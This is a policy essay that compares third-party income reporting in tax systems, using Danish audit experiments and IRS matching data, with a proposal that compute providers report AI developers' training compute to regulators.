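# Third-party reporting and self-reporting: what tax compliance suggests for oversight of AI training compute

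## What the comparison between tax returns and AI training reports claims

Tax authorities learn what people earn through self-reporting and, for some kinds of income, third-party reporting. In self-reporting, a person or firm gives an authority information about itself, and no second source confirms it. In third-party reporting, someone who deals with that person or firm gives the authority the information, as when an employer or bank reports a person's income. People declare income far more accurately when a third party also reports it.

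Oversight of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on self-reporting. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warned that AI companies' statements about themselves may be unreliable because the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. But many of these companies train their models on rented computers, and the firms that rent out the computers keep records of the rentals. Reports based on those records might check an AI company's statements as an employer's report checks a worker's tax return.

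A worker in the United States with one job declares wages that the IRS (Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority) already has on record. After the end of the year, the employer must complete Form W-2, which shows the wages it paid and the taxes it withheld, and send one copy to the Social Security Administration and others to the worker. The copy that the worker keeps has a printed notice that the IRS is receiving the same information and that a worker who leaves taxable income off the return may face a penalty. On the same form, the IRS instructs the worker to enter the amount from box 1 on the wages line of the tax return.

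A developer (a company that trains AI models) might rent several thousand specialized chips for a few months to train a new model. The chip supplier meters the rental, since customers often pay by the chip-hour (one AI chip rented for one hour), as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out. If a law requires the developer to tell a regulator how much computing the training took, there is a second record of the job, just as there is for the wage, because the supplier keeps one for its own commercial reasons. But the supplier does not send the regulator a copy in the ordinary course of billing, and the developer knows that.

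### Information returns, matching and withholding

An information return is the form on which a third party reports a payment to the tax authority. In the United States, the W-2 covers wages, and the 1099 forms cover interest, dividends, sales through a broker, payments to independent contractors and much else. *The Tax Information Gap at the Top* (Blank and Glogower, 2023) cites an IRS projection of more than 3.9 billion information returns for 2021, some 2.6 billion of them from brokers and barter exchanges. Third parties don't have to report some small payments. Banks can leave out interest below $10 a year, and according to draft IRS instructions, the threshold for wages from which the employer withheld no tax recently rose from $600 to $2,000.

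The authority matches the third party's information return against the subject's own report, item by item, to find discrepancies. According to the IRS's *Topic no. 652, Notice of underreported income*, an automated system makes the first comparison, an examiner reviews the returns on which the figures seem to differ, and the IRS then writes to the taxpayer to propose a correction. An audit is a separate, more expensive process in which an official examines one return and asks for the documents behind it. Blank and Glogower note that audits were the only way US tax agents could verify what a person had declared before third-party reporting and withholding arrived in the 1940s.

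Withholding goes further than reporting because the payer deducts the tax and sends it to the authority before the recipient receives the money. A worker whose tax is withheld has little left to evade, and may need to file a return to get a refund.

Tax research often uses two measures of accuracy. The evasion rate is the share of true income that a thorough audit finds undeclared. The net misreporting percentage is the IRS's estimate of misreported income as a share of what taxpayers should have reported. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Years 2020 and 2021* (2023) puts it at 1 percent for income with substantial third-party reporting and withholding and 55 percent for income with little or no third-party reporting. The difference suggests that third-party reporting improves accuracy, but it does not isolate that effect, because wage earners and business owners also differ in other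 ways.

Lederman (2010), in *Reducing Information Gaps to Reduce the Tax Gap*, argues that a form sent by a third party changes what a taxpayer reports because the government obtains the information and, equally important in her account, because the taxpayer knows that the government has it. Much of the benefit should therefore come while the taxpayer is filling in the return, before the government checks it against the third party's form.

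### Training compute and the bill for it

An AI model learns from data through a very large number of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. Training compute is the number of these calculations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier developer is one that trains the most capable models. A compute provider is a company that supplies others with AI chips in data centers, usually by renting access.

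A provider bills for time, whereas training compute is a count of operations. To get from one to the other takes two more numbers:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed of the chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other chips.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP, on chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second at their peak, takes about 7 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization. That is 10,000 chips running continuously for a month, which requires planning and a large facility. But a bill for chip-hours gives only a rough estimate of the operations performed, because utilization varies. The same 7 million chip-hours amount to roughly 0.75 × 10^25 FLOP at 30 percent utilization and roughly 1.25 × 10^25 at 50 percent.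 If a legal duty began at 10^25, no one could tell from the bill alone whether the developer had crossed the line.

The count itself has two versions. During training, chips often repeat calculations in order to save memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)

 distinguishes model FLOP, which leave the repeats out, from hardware FLOP, which include them. The gap can be large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) in full, gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Two honest reports of one training run could differ by half unless the law specifies which operations to count.

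Laws on AI training generally apply only above a reporting threshold, set as an amount of training compute or chip capacity. Lawmakers have practical reasons for using such a threshold. More compute has predictably improved the general performance of models, according to Sastry and colleagues, and compute is easier to measure than data or algorithms. A high threshold also exempts nearly all of a provider's customers. But compute is only a proxy, and Sastry and colleagues caution that some narrow models could be dangerous despite needing little of it. A compute threshold singles out a handful of companies, whereas tax thresholds remove trivial payments from a system that covers almost everyone.

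### The claim

The claim under test is that developers would disclose their training compute more accurately if they knew that compute providers were also reporting it to an authority.

The claim covers only one number, the amount of compute used in training. A developer's disclosure may also cover safety tests or the data behind a model, and Heim and colleagues concede that a provider cannot verify such details without access to the customer's code and data. The claim does not assume that developers lie. Some errors would come from confusion over what to count, and a second report could expose those too.

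Parts of the idea already appear in other work. Sastry and colleagues include required reporting by both cloud providers and developers in a list of policy options, though they disagree among themselves about which options are desirable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes something closer to a W-2 for compute. Twice a year, providers would give the US export control agency or accredited auditors the total FLOP each customer used, supported by billing and utilization records. The purpose is to enforce possible limits on what certain restricted customers may rent, rather than to check a developer's disclosure.

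Heim and colleagues also draw a comparison with taxation, but to selective audits. In their example, credible evidence emerges that someone has trained a sophisticated model, and regulators then ask compute providers to help confirm that the developer followed the rules. Such a check starts from a suspicion, whereas employers file W-2s every year whether or not anyone suspects the worker, and the worker knows to expect this. Routine reporting by compute providers is therefore a stronger proposal than the one Heim and colleagues compare to an audit, and evidence about matching tax returns against third-party reports does not necessarily apply to checks on request.

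In many cases they would have providers keep records in-house and release them only under existing legal powers, but they accept that regulators may want to require routine reports of large training runs. They also sketch an arrangement in which the developer gives its usage figures to the provider, which compares them with actual use and flags inconsistencies. In taxation, the authority does this matching. A provider could also refuse access to its chips until the developer proves that it has notified the government, which is roughly comparable to tax withholding.

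Critics of the tax half of the comparison argue that modern tax administration succeeds because business firms foster compliance, rather than because third parties report. *Information Matters in Tax Enforcement* (Lederman and Dugan, 2020) rejects this view and argues that firms themselves comply more when individuals report on them. The dispute matters here because AI developers are firms, while the familiar figures on wages describe individuals.

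### Five conditions

Information returns work much better for some kinds of income than for others. The claim can be tested against five conditions, drawn from the reasons tax scholars give for why the returns work poorly for some income and from the ways a developer might avoid a provider's report.

1. The reporter is independent of the subject. Blank and Glogower describe a customer who fails to file the required form on a contractor in exchange for a lower price. A compute provider might likewise have a stake in the developer it reports on, or be the same company.

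2. The reporter observes the quantity that matters. Lederman expected little from a rule that made online auction sites report their sellers' gross receipts, because the sites do not know what the sellers paid for the goods and so cannot report the profit. For compute, the corresponding worry is the distance between chip-hours and FLOP.

3. The authority can join the reports to one subject. An employer reports each worker's full Social Security number, so wages from three jobs end up under one name. A developer could divide its training among several providers or rent through subsidiaries. Joining those reports would take a common identifier and sound know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies who its customer is and who owns it.

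4. The authority acts on mismatches. Blank and Glogower expect little from information returns where taxpayers and third parties face no real consequences for failing to file them properly. An AI regulator would need penalties as well as staff who can tell a false statement from a difference in counting.

5. Coverage has no easy exit. Taxpayers can move money into offshore accounts or into businesses of their own, where reporting is thinner. Developers might train abroad or build their own data centers, and Heim and colleagues hold that their scheme depends on adoption by many countries, since AI work could otherwise migrate to places with less oversight.

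## The Danish audit experiment

Denmark has some of the most detailed evidence on which income people leave off their tax returns. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyzes an experiment in which the Danish tax authority audited a large random sample of taxpayers and, a year later, threatened some of them with another audit. The researchers wanted to know whether Danes declare nearly all of their income because they are unwilling to cheat or because they are unable to. If third-party reporting explains the accuracy of Danish returns, reports from compute providers might have a similar effect on AI developers, but the returns offer few lessons for AI oversight if the explanation is honesty.

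### Audits, letters and pre-filled returns

The authority drew a stratified sample of 42,784 people, representative of Danish income tax filers, and split it at random. It thoroughly audited the 2006 returns of one half and deliberately did not audit the other half. Nobody in the audited half was warned before filing, so their returns show what people declare in ordinary circumstances. People who expected an audit would probably have been more careful.

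Examiners went through every line of each return. They had reports from employers, banks and credit card companies, documents from the taxpayer, and detailed records of wealth, according to *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019), which used later rounds of the same audit program. For example, if someone's wealth had grown by more than their declared income could explain, an examiner could infer that they had undeclared work.

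In the spring, the Danish tax authority sends taxpayers a return already filled in with figures from employers, banks and other third parties. Taxpayers can correct those figures and must add any missing income. If they do nothing, the pre-filled return becomes final. They can therefore hide self-reported income by not adding it, but to hide income reported by a third party they have to change a figure the authority entered.

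In 2008, before the next filing deadline, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen employees from both halves of the sample. It told some recipients that it would certainly audit them and others that it would audit half of the people in their group. Other employees received no letter. The pre-filled returns had already gone out, so the researchers could see whether the threat of an audit led people to change the figures on them.

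### Evasion by type of income

Examiners found that people had failed to declare 0.23 percent of their third-party-reported positive income and 17.1 percent of their self-reported positive income. Positive income here means income before losses and deductions. The rates were similar within self-employment income alone, at 0.33 percent for the part third parties reported and 17.7 percent for the rest. Third parties reported about 95 percent of all income in Denmark, so overall evasion was modest even though people failed to declare a sizable share of self-reported income.

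These rates include honest mistakes. An examiner who finds an undeclared payment often cannot tell whether the taxpayer hid it or forgot it.

Accounts of the study often quote a much higher evasion rate for self-reported income, 41.6 percent (37 percent in the working paper). That figure is a share of net income, meaning income after losses and deductions, which is small for self-reported items. For example, if taxpayers have 100 units of self-reported income and 60 units of legitimate deductions, and hide 17 units of the income, they hide 17 percent of their positive income but 42.5 percent of their net income of 40. With deductions of 90 units, they would hide 170 percent of net income. Exaggerated deductions raise the net rate further because they also reduce declared net income. The 41.6 percent figure correctly measures missing net income, but it can overstate the share of earnings that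 people conceal. The 17.1 percent figure is the better one to compare with 0.23 percent.

### Why evasion stops where third-party reports begin

The standard economic model of tax evasion, which Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972, treats evasion as a gamble in which the taxpayer weighs the tax saved against the chance of detection and the penalty. Because audits are rare in most countries and penalties are moderate, the model seems to predict far more evasion than there is. Some researchers concluded that a sense of duty must explain the difference.

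Kleven and colleagues keep the gamble but let the chance of detection depend on how much the taxpayer hides. Their model uses these symbols:

- e is the amount of income that the taxpayer does not declare.
- p(e) is the probability that the authority detects it.
- θ (theta) is the penalty, as a fraction of the evaded tax.
- τ (tau) is the tax rate.
- ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of detection, meaning the percentage by which p(e) rises when e rises by 1 percent.

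A taxpayer who hides e saves τe in tax. If the authority detects it, the taxpayer pays back τe along with a penalty of θτe. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the value of the gamble is

expected gain = τe − p(e)(1 + θ)τe

Hiding one more unit saves another τ in tax. It also raises the expected cost in two ways: the taxpayer has more to pay back if caught, and detection becomes more likely for everything already hidden. The taxpayer stops at the point where the extra saving equals the extra cost:

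τ = τ(1 + θ)[p(e) + e·p′(e)]

Here p′(e) is the rate at which the probability of detection rises as e grows. The tax rate cancels out. Since ε = e·p′(e)/p(e), the term in square brackets equals p(e)(1 + ε), and the condition becomes

p(e)(1 + θ)(1 + ε) = 1

The left side is the expected cost of evading one more unit of tax. While it is below 1, the taxpayer gains on average by hiding more income. If the chance of detection did not depend on how much the taxpayer hid, ε would be zero, and anyone facing a low audit rate and a moderate penalty would hide all their income.

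Third-party reporting makes p(e) rise steeply once evasion exceeds the income that nobody else has reported. A sensible evader hides that income first, while the chance of detection is low. Any further evasion has to come out of income that an employer or bank has already reported, and matching those reports against the tax return exposes the shortfall. The probability of detection therefore climbs from near zero to near one over a small range of e, so ε becomes very large.

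Take a taxpayer with 95 units of third-party-reported income and 5 units of self-reported income, a split close to the Danish average. Suppose the tax rate is 40 percent, the penalty equals the evaded tax (θ = 1), and the authority has a 5 percent chance of finding hidden self-reported income. Suppose also that a mismatch on third-party-reported income leads to an audit that uncovers all hidden income. Apart from the income split, these assumptions are illustrative and do not come from Danish data.

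| Income hidden | Chance of detection | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 5% | 1.08 |
| 5 units | 5% | 1.80 |
| 6 units | 95% | −2.16 |
| 20 units | 100% | −8.00 |

Each of the first 5 units adds 0.36 to the expected gain. The sixth unit turns the gain into a loss because it exposes the other five as well. In the formula, p(e)(1 + θ) is 0.1 at 5 units, so the taxpayer should stop there if 1 + ε is at least 10. That requires the chance of detection to rise by at least 9 percentage points per unit, and in the example it rises by 90.

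This taxpayer hides all 5 self-reported units and declares the other 95, and so looks 95 percent honest. If no third party reported anything and all 100 units carried a 5 percent risk, the same person would hide everything, for an expected gain of 36. Kleven and colleagues describe such taxpayers as unable, rather than unwilling, to cheat.

The size of the penalty matters less than what the authority does after it finds a mismatch. Without a penalty, the expected gain would be 0.12 from hiding 6 units and 1.90 from hiding 5, so the taxpayer would still stop at 5. But if there were no penalty and the authority corrected only the mismatched item, without checking the rest of the return, hiding the sixth unit would bring a small gain of 0.02. An AI regulator that received providers' reports and asked only for corrected figures would have the same weakness.

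Under the same model, if a developer trained on both rented chips and its own and wanted to misreport, it would probably leave out the work on its own chips, because no provider could contradict its report.

The behavior of Danish evaders broadly fits the model. Among those with some self-reported income, the most common pattern was to hide all of it and declare everything that third parties had reported. But the simple version of the model predicts that nearly everyone with self-reported income would do this, and examiners found only 17.1 percent of self-reported positive income missing. Alstadsæter and colleagues cite a finding from the same study that 44.9 percent of self-employed Danes evaded tax, so the audits detected no evasion by more than half. Some of them may have hidden income that the examiners missed, others may have overestimated the risk, and some were presumably honest. Inability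 to evade, which can explain why people declare their wages, does not explain why they declare most of the income that only they report.

### How people responded to audits and threats

People the authority had audited declared more self-reported income the following year than people it had not audited. A plausible reason is that the audit raised their estimate of p(e). The audits had no effect on third-party-reported income.

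The letters also raised self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income. The increase was larger with letters that threatened an audit with certainty than with letters that threatened a 50 percent chance of one. Many recipients had not been audited in the experiment, so the threat alone was enough to change what they declared. This supports Lederman's view that information returns work partly through what the taxpayer expects.

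The lack of an effect on third-party-reported income is weaker evidence for third-party reporting than it may seem. People were already declaring 99.77 percent of that income, so audits and letters could barely raise the share. The result would be the same whether third-party reporting, withholding or habit had made the declarations accurate.

Kleven and colleagues also tested whether higher tax rates lead to more evasion. In the simple model they do not, because the tax rate cancels out. To test this, they used large kinks in the Danish tax schedule, the income levels where the rate on each additional krone jumps. Higher marginal rates did increase the evasion of self-reported income, but the effect was small compared with legal tax avoidance and other changes in behavior. The chance of detection seems to matter more than the amount at stake, although nobody in the Danish sample had as much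 at stake as a company deciding whether to disclose a large training run.

### Evasion that the audits missed

An audit measures only the evasion that an examiner can find. Alstadsæter and colleagues examined the Danish random audits for 2008, 2010 and 2012, which covered 18,985 people. The audits found that people evaded 2.2 percent of the personal taxes they owed, and less than 5 percent in every wealth group. But these figures don't include any offshore evasion, because an examiner who suspects a hidden foreign account passes the case to a specialist unit, whose findings come too late for the study.

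Alstadsæter and colleagues used customer lists leaked from offshore financial institutions, including a Swiss bank, and records of people who had confessed under tax amnesties. They estimate that the richest 0.01 percent of Scandinavian households evaded about 25 percent of their taxes by hiding wealth abroad, compared with 0.6 percent for the whole population. The 25 percent estimate depends on how much Scandinavian wealth is in tax havens, which nobody observes directly. It falls to 12 percent if Scandinavians hold offshore wealth only in Switzerland, and rises to 40 percent if they hold as large a share of their wealth offshore as the world average. Even the lowest estimate is about three times what the random audits found among the richest.

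The audits are therefore a good guide to ordinary taxpayers but a poor one to the few people with the most money and the best advice. Frontier developers are more like those few, since they can pay specialists to arrange their affairs.

Most of the evasion that the audits missed probably involved income that no third party had reported to the Danish authority, such as interest on a secret Swiss account. If so, the true gap in evasion between self-reported and third-party-reported income is wider than the audits found. An employer and a worker who agree to report a false wage may be an exception, since their records match and an examiner may accept them. Alstadsæter and colleagues note that the IRS scales up the evasion its random audits uncover, which is one reason US estimates of evasion are higher than Danish ones.

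### Whether third-party reporting was the cause

The authority chose at random whom to audit and whom to threaten with an audit, but not whose income third parties would report. The contrast between 0.23 and 17.1 percent may therefore have causes other than third-party reporting, as may the gap in the IRS's figures.

In the Danish study, people commonly hid self-reported income while declaring everything else. This pattern is the study's strongest support for the view that compliance depends more on the income than on the person. A plumber might, for example, declare the whole of a salary from a firm but leave out private weekend jobs. A general lack of honesty cannot explain the difference, because the same person filled in both lines. A comparison between employees and the self-employed would be weaker evidence, because people who resent paying tax may choose self-employment to make hiding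 income easier, and high evasion among the self-employed would then reflect who they are.

This comparison still does not isolate the effect of third-party reporting. The plumber's salary is a single figure that the employer has worked out, while the weekend earnings come from many small payments, some in cash, with costs to subtract. Those payments are easier to forget and harder for anyone to trace. The plumber may also feel less obliged to report the weekend money. The self-employment figures of 0.33 and 17.7 percent reduce this problem, since both are for income of the same broad type, but payments that a third party reports may still be larger or better documented than those that no third party reports.

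The Danish system also combines third-party reporting with other measures. Employers withhold tax from wages as well as reporting them, and the tax authority prints the reported figures on the return before the taxpayer sees it. Some people may leave those figures alone because changing them takes effort. The 0.23 percent figure reflects all of these measures together, and the experiment doesn't show what it would be with third-party reporting alone. A compute provider's report would come without the other measures unless a regulator added them. A regulator could easily copy one of them by sending each developer a form already filled in with the provider's figures.

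If an employer pays a wage in cash and doesn't report it, the wage counts as self-reported income. The very low evasion rate for third-party-reported income therefore doesn't measure how often third parties fail to report. For compute, the corresponding risk is a provider that never files a report.

### What happened when Denmark added new reports

When a government starts requiring third parties to report something that only taxpayers reported before, the change comes closer to a test of third-party reporting itself. Denmark has made at least two such changes.

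In 2008 Denmark introduced information reporting for charitable deductions. Gillitzer and Skov (2018), in *The use of third-party information reporting for tax deductions*, found that the number of deductions claimed doubled and their total value rose by 15 percent. They attribute the increase to donations that people could have deducted before but had not. The added claims must have been small, averaging about 15 percent of the earlier average if the existing claims did not change. A randomized audit experiment before the reform had not detected these unclaimed deductions, so audits can also miss errors that cost the taxpayer money. The new reports made returns more accurate by correcting oversights, which reduced tax revenue. Reports from compute providers might likewise reveal unintentional miscounting by developers.

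The second case involves people with more reason to hide something. On 14 January 2019, the Danish tax authority ordered the country's cryptocurrency exchanges, where people trade assets such as Bitcoin, to hand over all customer transactions for 2016 to 2018. *Enforcing Taxes on Cryptocurrencies* (Boas and Barake, 2024) compares 9,903 investors who had used Danish exchanges before the order with 8,088 who had used only foreign exchanges, which the order did not cover. Until the order, the two groups' declared gains had followed a similar pattern. By the 2020 tax year, the Danish-exchange group's declared gains had risen relative to the other group's by an amount equal to 104 percent of the Danish-exchange group's 2017 level.

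That doubling started from a very low base. Boas and Barake estimate that these investors had declared only 11.2 percent of their gains in 2017, and that the order led them to declare an additional 26.5 percent of their actual gains in 2020. These figures imply that the share they declared rose from about a ninth to somewhat more than a third. The estimate assumes that, without the order, their declared gains would have fallen as the other group's did and their rate of compliance would have stayed the same. Even if the estimate is well off, the share is still far below the 99.77 percent of third-party-reported income that Danes declared in 2006.

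Several differences might account for the weaker response. Investors had to calculate their own gains and enter them in a catch-all line of the return. The exchanges did not systematically record taxpayer numbers before 2019, so the authority had to match customers by name, birth date and address, and it failed to link about half of the customers across both batches of data to a taxpayer. The data also came through special orders covering past years, the second in May 2022, whereas employers report every year. The study cannot separate these explanations, but each corresponds to a choice a regulator would face when designing compute reports.

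Large investors complied more. By 2021, investors who declared nothing accounted for 55 percent of sales among the tenth of investors with the highest annual sales, and around 90 percent among everyone else. Boas and Barake suggest that this is because large investors expect more scrutiny. This is mildly encouraging for compute, where every developer above a high reporting threshold would be large and conspicuous.

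Some investors responded by moving to foreign exchanges. Boas and Barake used bank transfers to those exchanges as a sign of trading there, and followed 835 people who had used both Danish and foreign exchanges before the order. These people became 45.8 percent more likely to make such a transfer in a given quarter, compared with people who had used only foreign exchanges. Boas and Barake estimate that the increase in foreign activity equaled between 3.7 and 32.7 percent of earlier activity on Danish exchanges. The lower figure assumes that only investors who already had foreign accounts moved, and the upper figure assumes that all investors moved as readily as they did. The shift became statistically significant within two quarters of the order, sooner than the rise in declared gains, which took until the 2020 tax year.

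Moving cryptocurrency to a foreign exchange takes little effort. Moving a training run on 10,000 chips would require a new contract and a data center with room for it, so a smaller share of developers might leave. But with only a few developers above the threshold, losing even one could remove a large part of what the reports were meant to cover.

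## How the United States matches tax returns against reports from payers

US taxpayers enter the figures on their returns themselves, whereas Danes start from a return that the tax authority has filled in. Months later, the IRS compares the taxpayer's figures with the information returns that payers file. The American system therefore relies less on prefilled figures than the Danish one and more on what the IRS does when a taxpayer's figure differs from a payer's.

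### From the payment to the notice

Suppose a company pays a freelance designer $8,000 in June 2025. The company asks for her taxpayer identification number, which the IRS uses to match forms from different payers to her return. Individuals usually give a Social Security number, and businesses give an employer identification number. If the designer gives no number, the company must withhold 24 percent of the payment, so she gains little by refusing.

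By the end of January 2026, the company must send the IRS a Form 1099-NEC, the 1099 for people who are not employees, and give the designer a copy. The IRS holds electronic forms for several days so that payers can correct mistakes, runs error checks and then loads the data into its main database. It also checks that the name and taxpayer number match. Guttman and Shropshire note that some forms arrive with an employer identification number, which the IRS must replace with the person's Social Security number. Each subsidiary of an AI developer would have its own number, which would not identify the subsidiary's owner.

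In April 2026 the designer files her return and leaves out the $8,000. *Tax Administration* (2020), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reports that the IRS receives billions of forms, which have different due dates and go to programs in different offices. Matching does not begin until late August or early September, partly because starting earlier would produce false mismatches from forms that had yet to arrive. Software then flags the designer's return. If an examiner agrees that something is missing, the IRS typically sends her a notice proposing an adjustment, which the tax news site Taxgirl (2026) identifies as a CP2000. She can accept the adjustment or explain the difference.

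At least 14 months have passed since the payment. This delay matters little for taxes, because the IRS can still collect the money with interest. But a developer could train and release a model in less time, so a regulator that wanted to act before release would need reports during training.

Earlier deadlines can help the IRS check returns before it pays refunds. For this reason, Congress moved the deadline for W-2s and for reports on contractors to January 31, one or two months earlier than before. GAO credits the change with helping to stop at least $1.8 billion in invalid refunds. The IRS also proposed ending an automatic 30-day extension for most other forms, but it kept the extension after payers objected that they needed the time to correct errors.

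A payer's report is also useful when the taxpayer files no return. The IRS can use information returns to prepare a substitute return and assess tax on it. In fiscal year 2025, it contacted taxpayers in 161,908 such cases and assessed $2.9 billion, according to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* (2026). Reports from compute providers could likewise expose a developer that had never declared a training run and so had left no statement to check.

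### How many mismatches the IRS pursues

The IRS received 4.47 billion information returns in fiscal year 2025. It closed 987,460 matching cases in which it had sent the taxpayer a notice, and assessed $5.9 billion in additional tax and interest, or about $6,000 per case. The work took the equivalent of 1,428 full-time staff, or one for roughly every 690 cases. Auditors recommended an average of about $54,000 in additional tax per case, but the IRS closed only half as many audits.

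Most mismatches never lead to a notice. An audit about a decade ago by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, found that the program flagged more than 20 million returns a year. If that number still holds, the IRS now follows up on about one in 20.

In 1991 the IRS's matching program flagged 11.3 million returns, according to TRAC's *IRS Computerized Document Matching Program*, a table of yearly results. Staff reviewed 37 percent of the flagged returns, contacted the taxpayer about 23 percent and adjusted the tax on 18 percent. In 1995 the program flagged slightly more returns, but staff reviewed only 13 percent and adjusted 5 percent. Many mismatches have an innocent explanation, even in a mature system with standard forms. Of the returns they reviewed, staff cleared 37 percent in 1991 and 44 percent in 1995 without contacting anyone.

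These numbers don't fit well with the model behind the Danish study, in which taxpayers who hide income that a third party has reported are almost certain to be detected. In the United States the software may detect almost every discrepancy, but the IRS acts on only a small share of them, and wage earners still report accurately. One explanation is that the IRS picks the larger discrepancies, so someone who left out a whole salary would face a much higher chance of follow-up than one in 20. Another is that taxpayers know the IRS has the form but don't know how rarely it follows up. If the second explanation matters, the deterrent could weaken as people learn the odds, and a few large AI developers with experienced lawyers would learn them quickly.

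Employers' reports on themselves offer a closer comparison for companies. The IRS compares the wages and taxes that employers declare on their employment tax returns with the totals on the W-2s they file. For tax year 2013, TIGTA counted 137,272 cases in which the two disagreed. The IRS followed up on 17 percent of them. The rest involved more than $7 billion in potential tax, about $61,000 per case, and the selection process did not ensure that staff took the largest cases first. The IRS can evidently leave large mismatches unexamined because it lacks staff or selects cases poorly, even when it has both sets of figures.

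A compute regulator would have perhaps a few dozen reports to compare, so it could pursue every mismatch if it had the expertise to judge them. The main tax matching program covers only individual income tax returns, so its record offers little direct evidence about companies such as AI developers.

### Misreporting at each level of visibility

To calculate the net misreporting percentage for an item, the IRS subtracts the total errors in the government's favor from the total errors in taxpayers' favor. It then divides the result by the total that taxpayers should have reported, counting losses as positive amounts. For example, if two people should each report $100, and one reports $70 while the other reports $110, the net misreported amount is $30 − $10 = $20, and the percentage is 20/200, or 10 percent.

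The IRS sorts income into four groups according to how much of it third parties make visible. Its estimates for tax years 2014 to 2016 are:

| What the IRS receives | Main examples | Net misreporting percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial reporting, with withholding | Wages | 1% |
| Substantial reporting, without withholding | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% |
| Some reporting | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
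| Little or no reporting | Sole proprietors' profits, rent, farm income | 55% |

The second row is the best indication of what reporting achieves without withholding. Misreporting is 49 percentage points lower there than in the bottom row, and another 5 points lower where payers also withhold. Most of the improvement therefore comes with reporting, but adding withholding is associated with a five-sixths reduction in the misreporting that remains.

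Reporting raises the chance of detection, whereas withholding removes most of what a taxpayer could gain by evading. A provider's report on training compute would only raise the chance of detection, so the 6 percent figure is a fairer benchmark for it than the 1 percent figure that advocates of third-party reporting often cite. Even 6 percent may be too optimistic. Capital gains are in the third row although brokers report most sales, partly because brokers do not always report what the seller originally paid. Similarly, a bill for chip-hours does not show how much of the chips' capacity was used.

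Like the Danish figures, the table does not show how much of the difference is due to reporting. The second row does not isolate reporting, because many pension payers also withhold some tax. GAO points out that the IRS gave no scale for telling "substantial" reporting from "some".

The closest Danish counterpart to the 55 percent figure is the 41.6 percent rate for net income, because sole proprietors report profit after expenses. The 55 percent figure also includes an estimate of what examiners missed. To make this estimate, the IRS compares examiners with one another, estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found and scales up the results of its random audits. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) found that this adjustment raised estimated tax losses from sole proprietors from $34 billion to $80 billion a year. The IRS acknowledges that it doesn't know whether the adjusted estimate is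 too high or too low. It would be too low if every examiner missed the same scheme, and too high if some examiners wrongly classed honest returns as false.

### A decade-old set of audits

The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. In its latest official figure, the IRS (2024) put the gap at $696 billion for tax year 2022 and found that taxpayers still paid about 85 percent of their taxes voluntarily and on time. The agency attributed the gap's growth to a larger economy and changes in the sources of income, not to a change in behavior.

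The data could hardly have led to another conclusion, because the projection applies compliance rates from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns to 2022 incomes. If people had become more or less honest since those audits, the projection would have missed most of the change. The IRS also examined only 3,400 randomly selected returns for 2016, compared with about 14,200 for 2015, and GAO notes that the IRS limited the 2016 sample to returns needed for estimates of improper payments.

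No newer estimate had appeared by November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). The $606 billion is what remains of the $696 billion after late payments and enforcement. The IRS had planned to publish an update, covering tax year 2023, in the fall of 2025, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, cites a *New York Times* report that the Trump administration had held it up. Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, has questioned the value of the estimates and wants to focus on the part of the gap the IRS could realistically close.

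GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) uses newer data, from 2018 through 2024, and puts annual losses from tax fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion. Fraud is narrower than the tax gap, which also includes honest mistakes, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The broad pattern in the table is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, because the IRS's estimates for 2011 to 2013 showed the same contrast between income that payers report and income that they don't. But official estimates don't yet show whether taxpayers have remained as accurate since the recent cuts in enforcement. That evidence would be more useful to a new regulator, which would also start with few staff.

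### Where the reports run out

For 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated that individuals underreported $278 billion of income tax a year. Sole proprietors' income accounted for $80 billion of that and wages for only $7 billion, even though far more people earn wages. Interest and dividends accounted for about $1 billion each.

Generally, only businesses must report payments, so a family that pays a plumber files nothing. When a business customer sends a form, the form shows what it paid the plumber but not the plumber's costs. GAO examined random audits for 2014 and 2015 and estimated that 65 percent of people with sole proprietor income underreported it, by about $13,500 on average. Another 28 percent reported it correctly, and the rest reported too much. These figures include only the errors that examiners found.

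A partnership must send the IRS a Schedule K-1 stating each partner's share of the profit, but this is a weaker check than it appears because the partners may own and run the business that files the form. The form is also only as accurate as the partnership's own accounts. GAO warns that the tax gap estimates may be too low for partnerships and offshore accounts, where even the best examiners may miss complex schemes. In one IRS pilot, regular examiners and specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems on the same returns.

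The share of the tax gap owed by the rich is uncertain. Natasha Sarin, a former Treasury official, said in NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) that the top 1 percent of earners account for roughly a third of it. The estimate is hard to check because people who hide income look poorer than they are. Of the taxpayers who reported losses or no income, about 37 percent moved into a higher income category after an audit.

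Blank and Glogower attribute the information gap for the richest taxpayers to rules that usually tie the duty to report to a particular activity, such as paying a wage. People with good advisers can earn their money through other activities. Blank and Glogower favor additional reporting duties that depend on a taxpayer's income or wealth. A training-compute threshold is also tied to an activity, and a developer with good advisers might restructure its training so that no single run crosses it.

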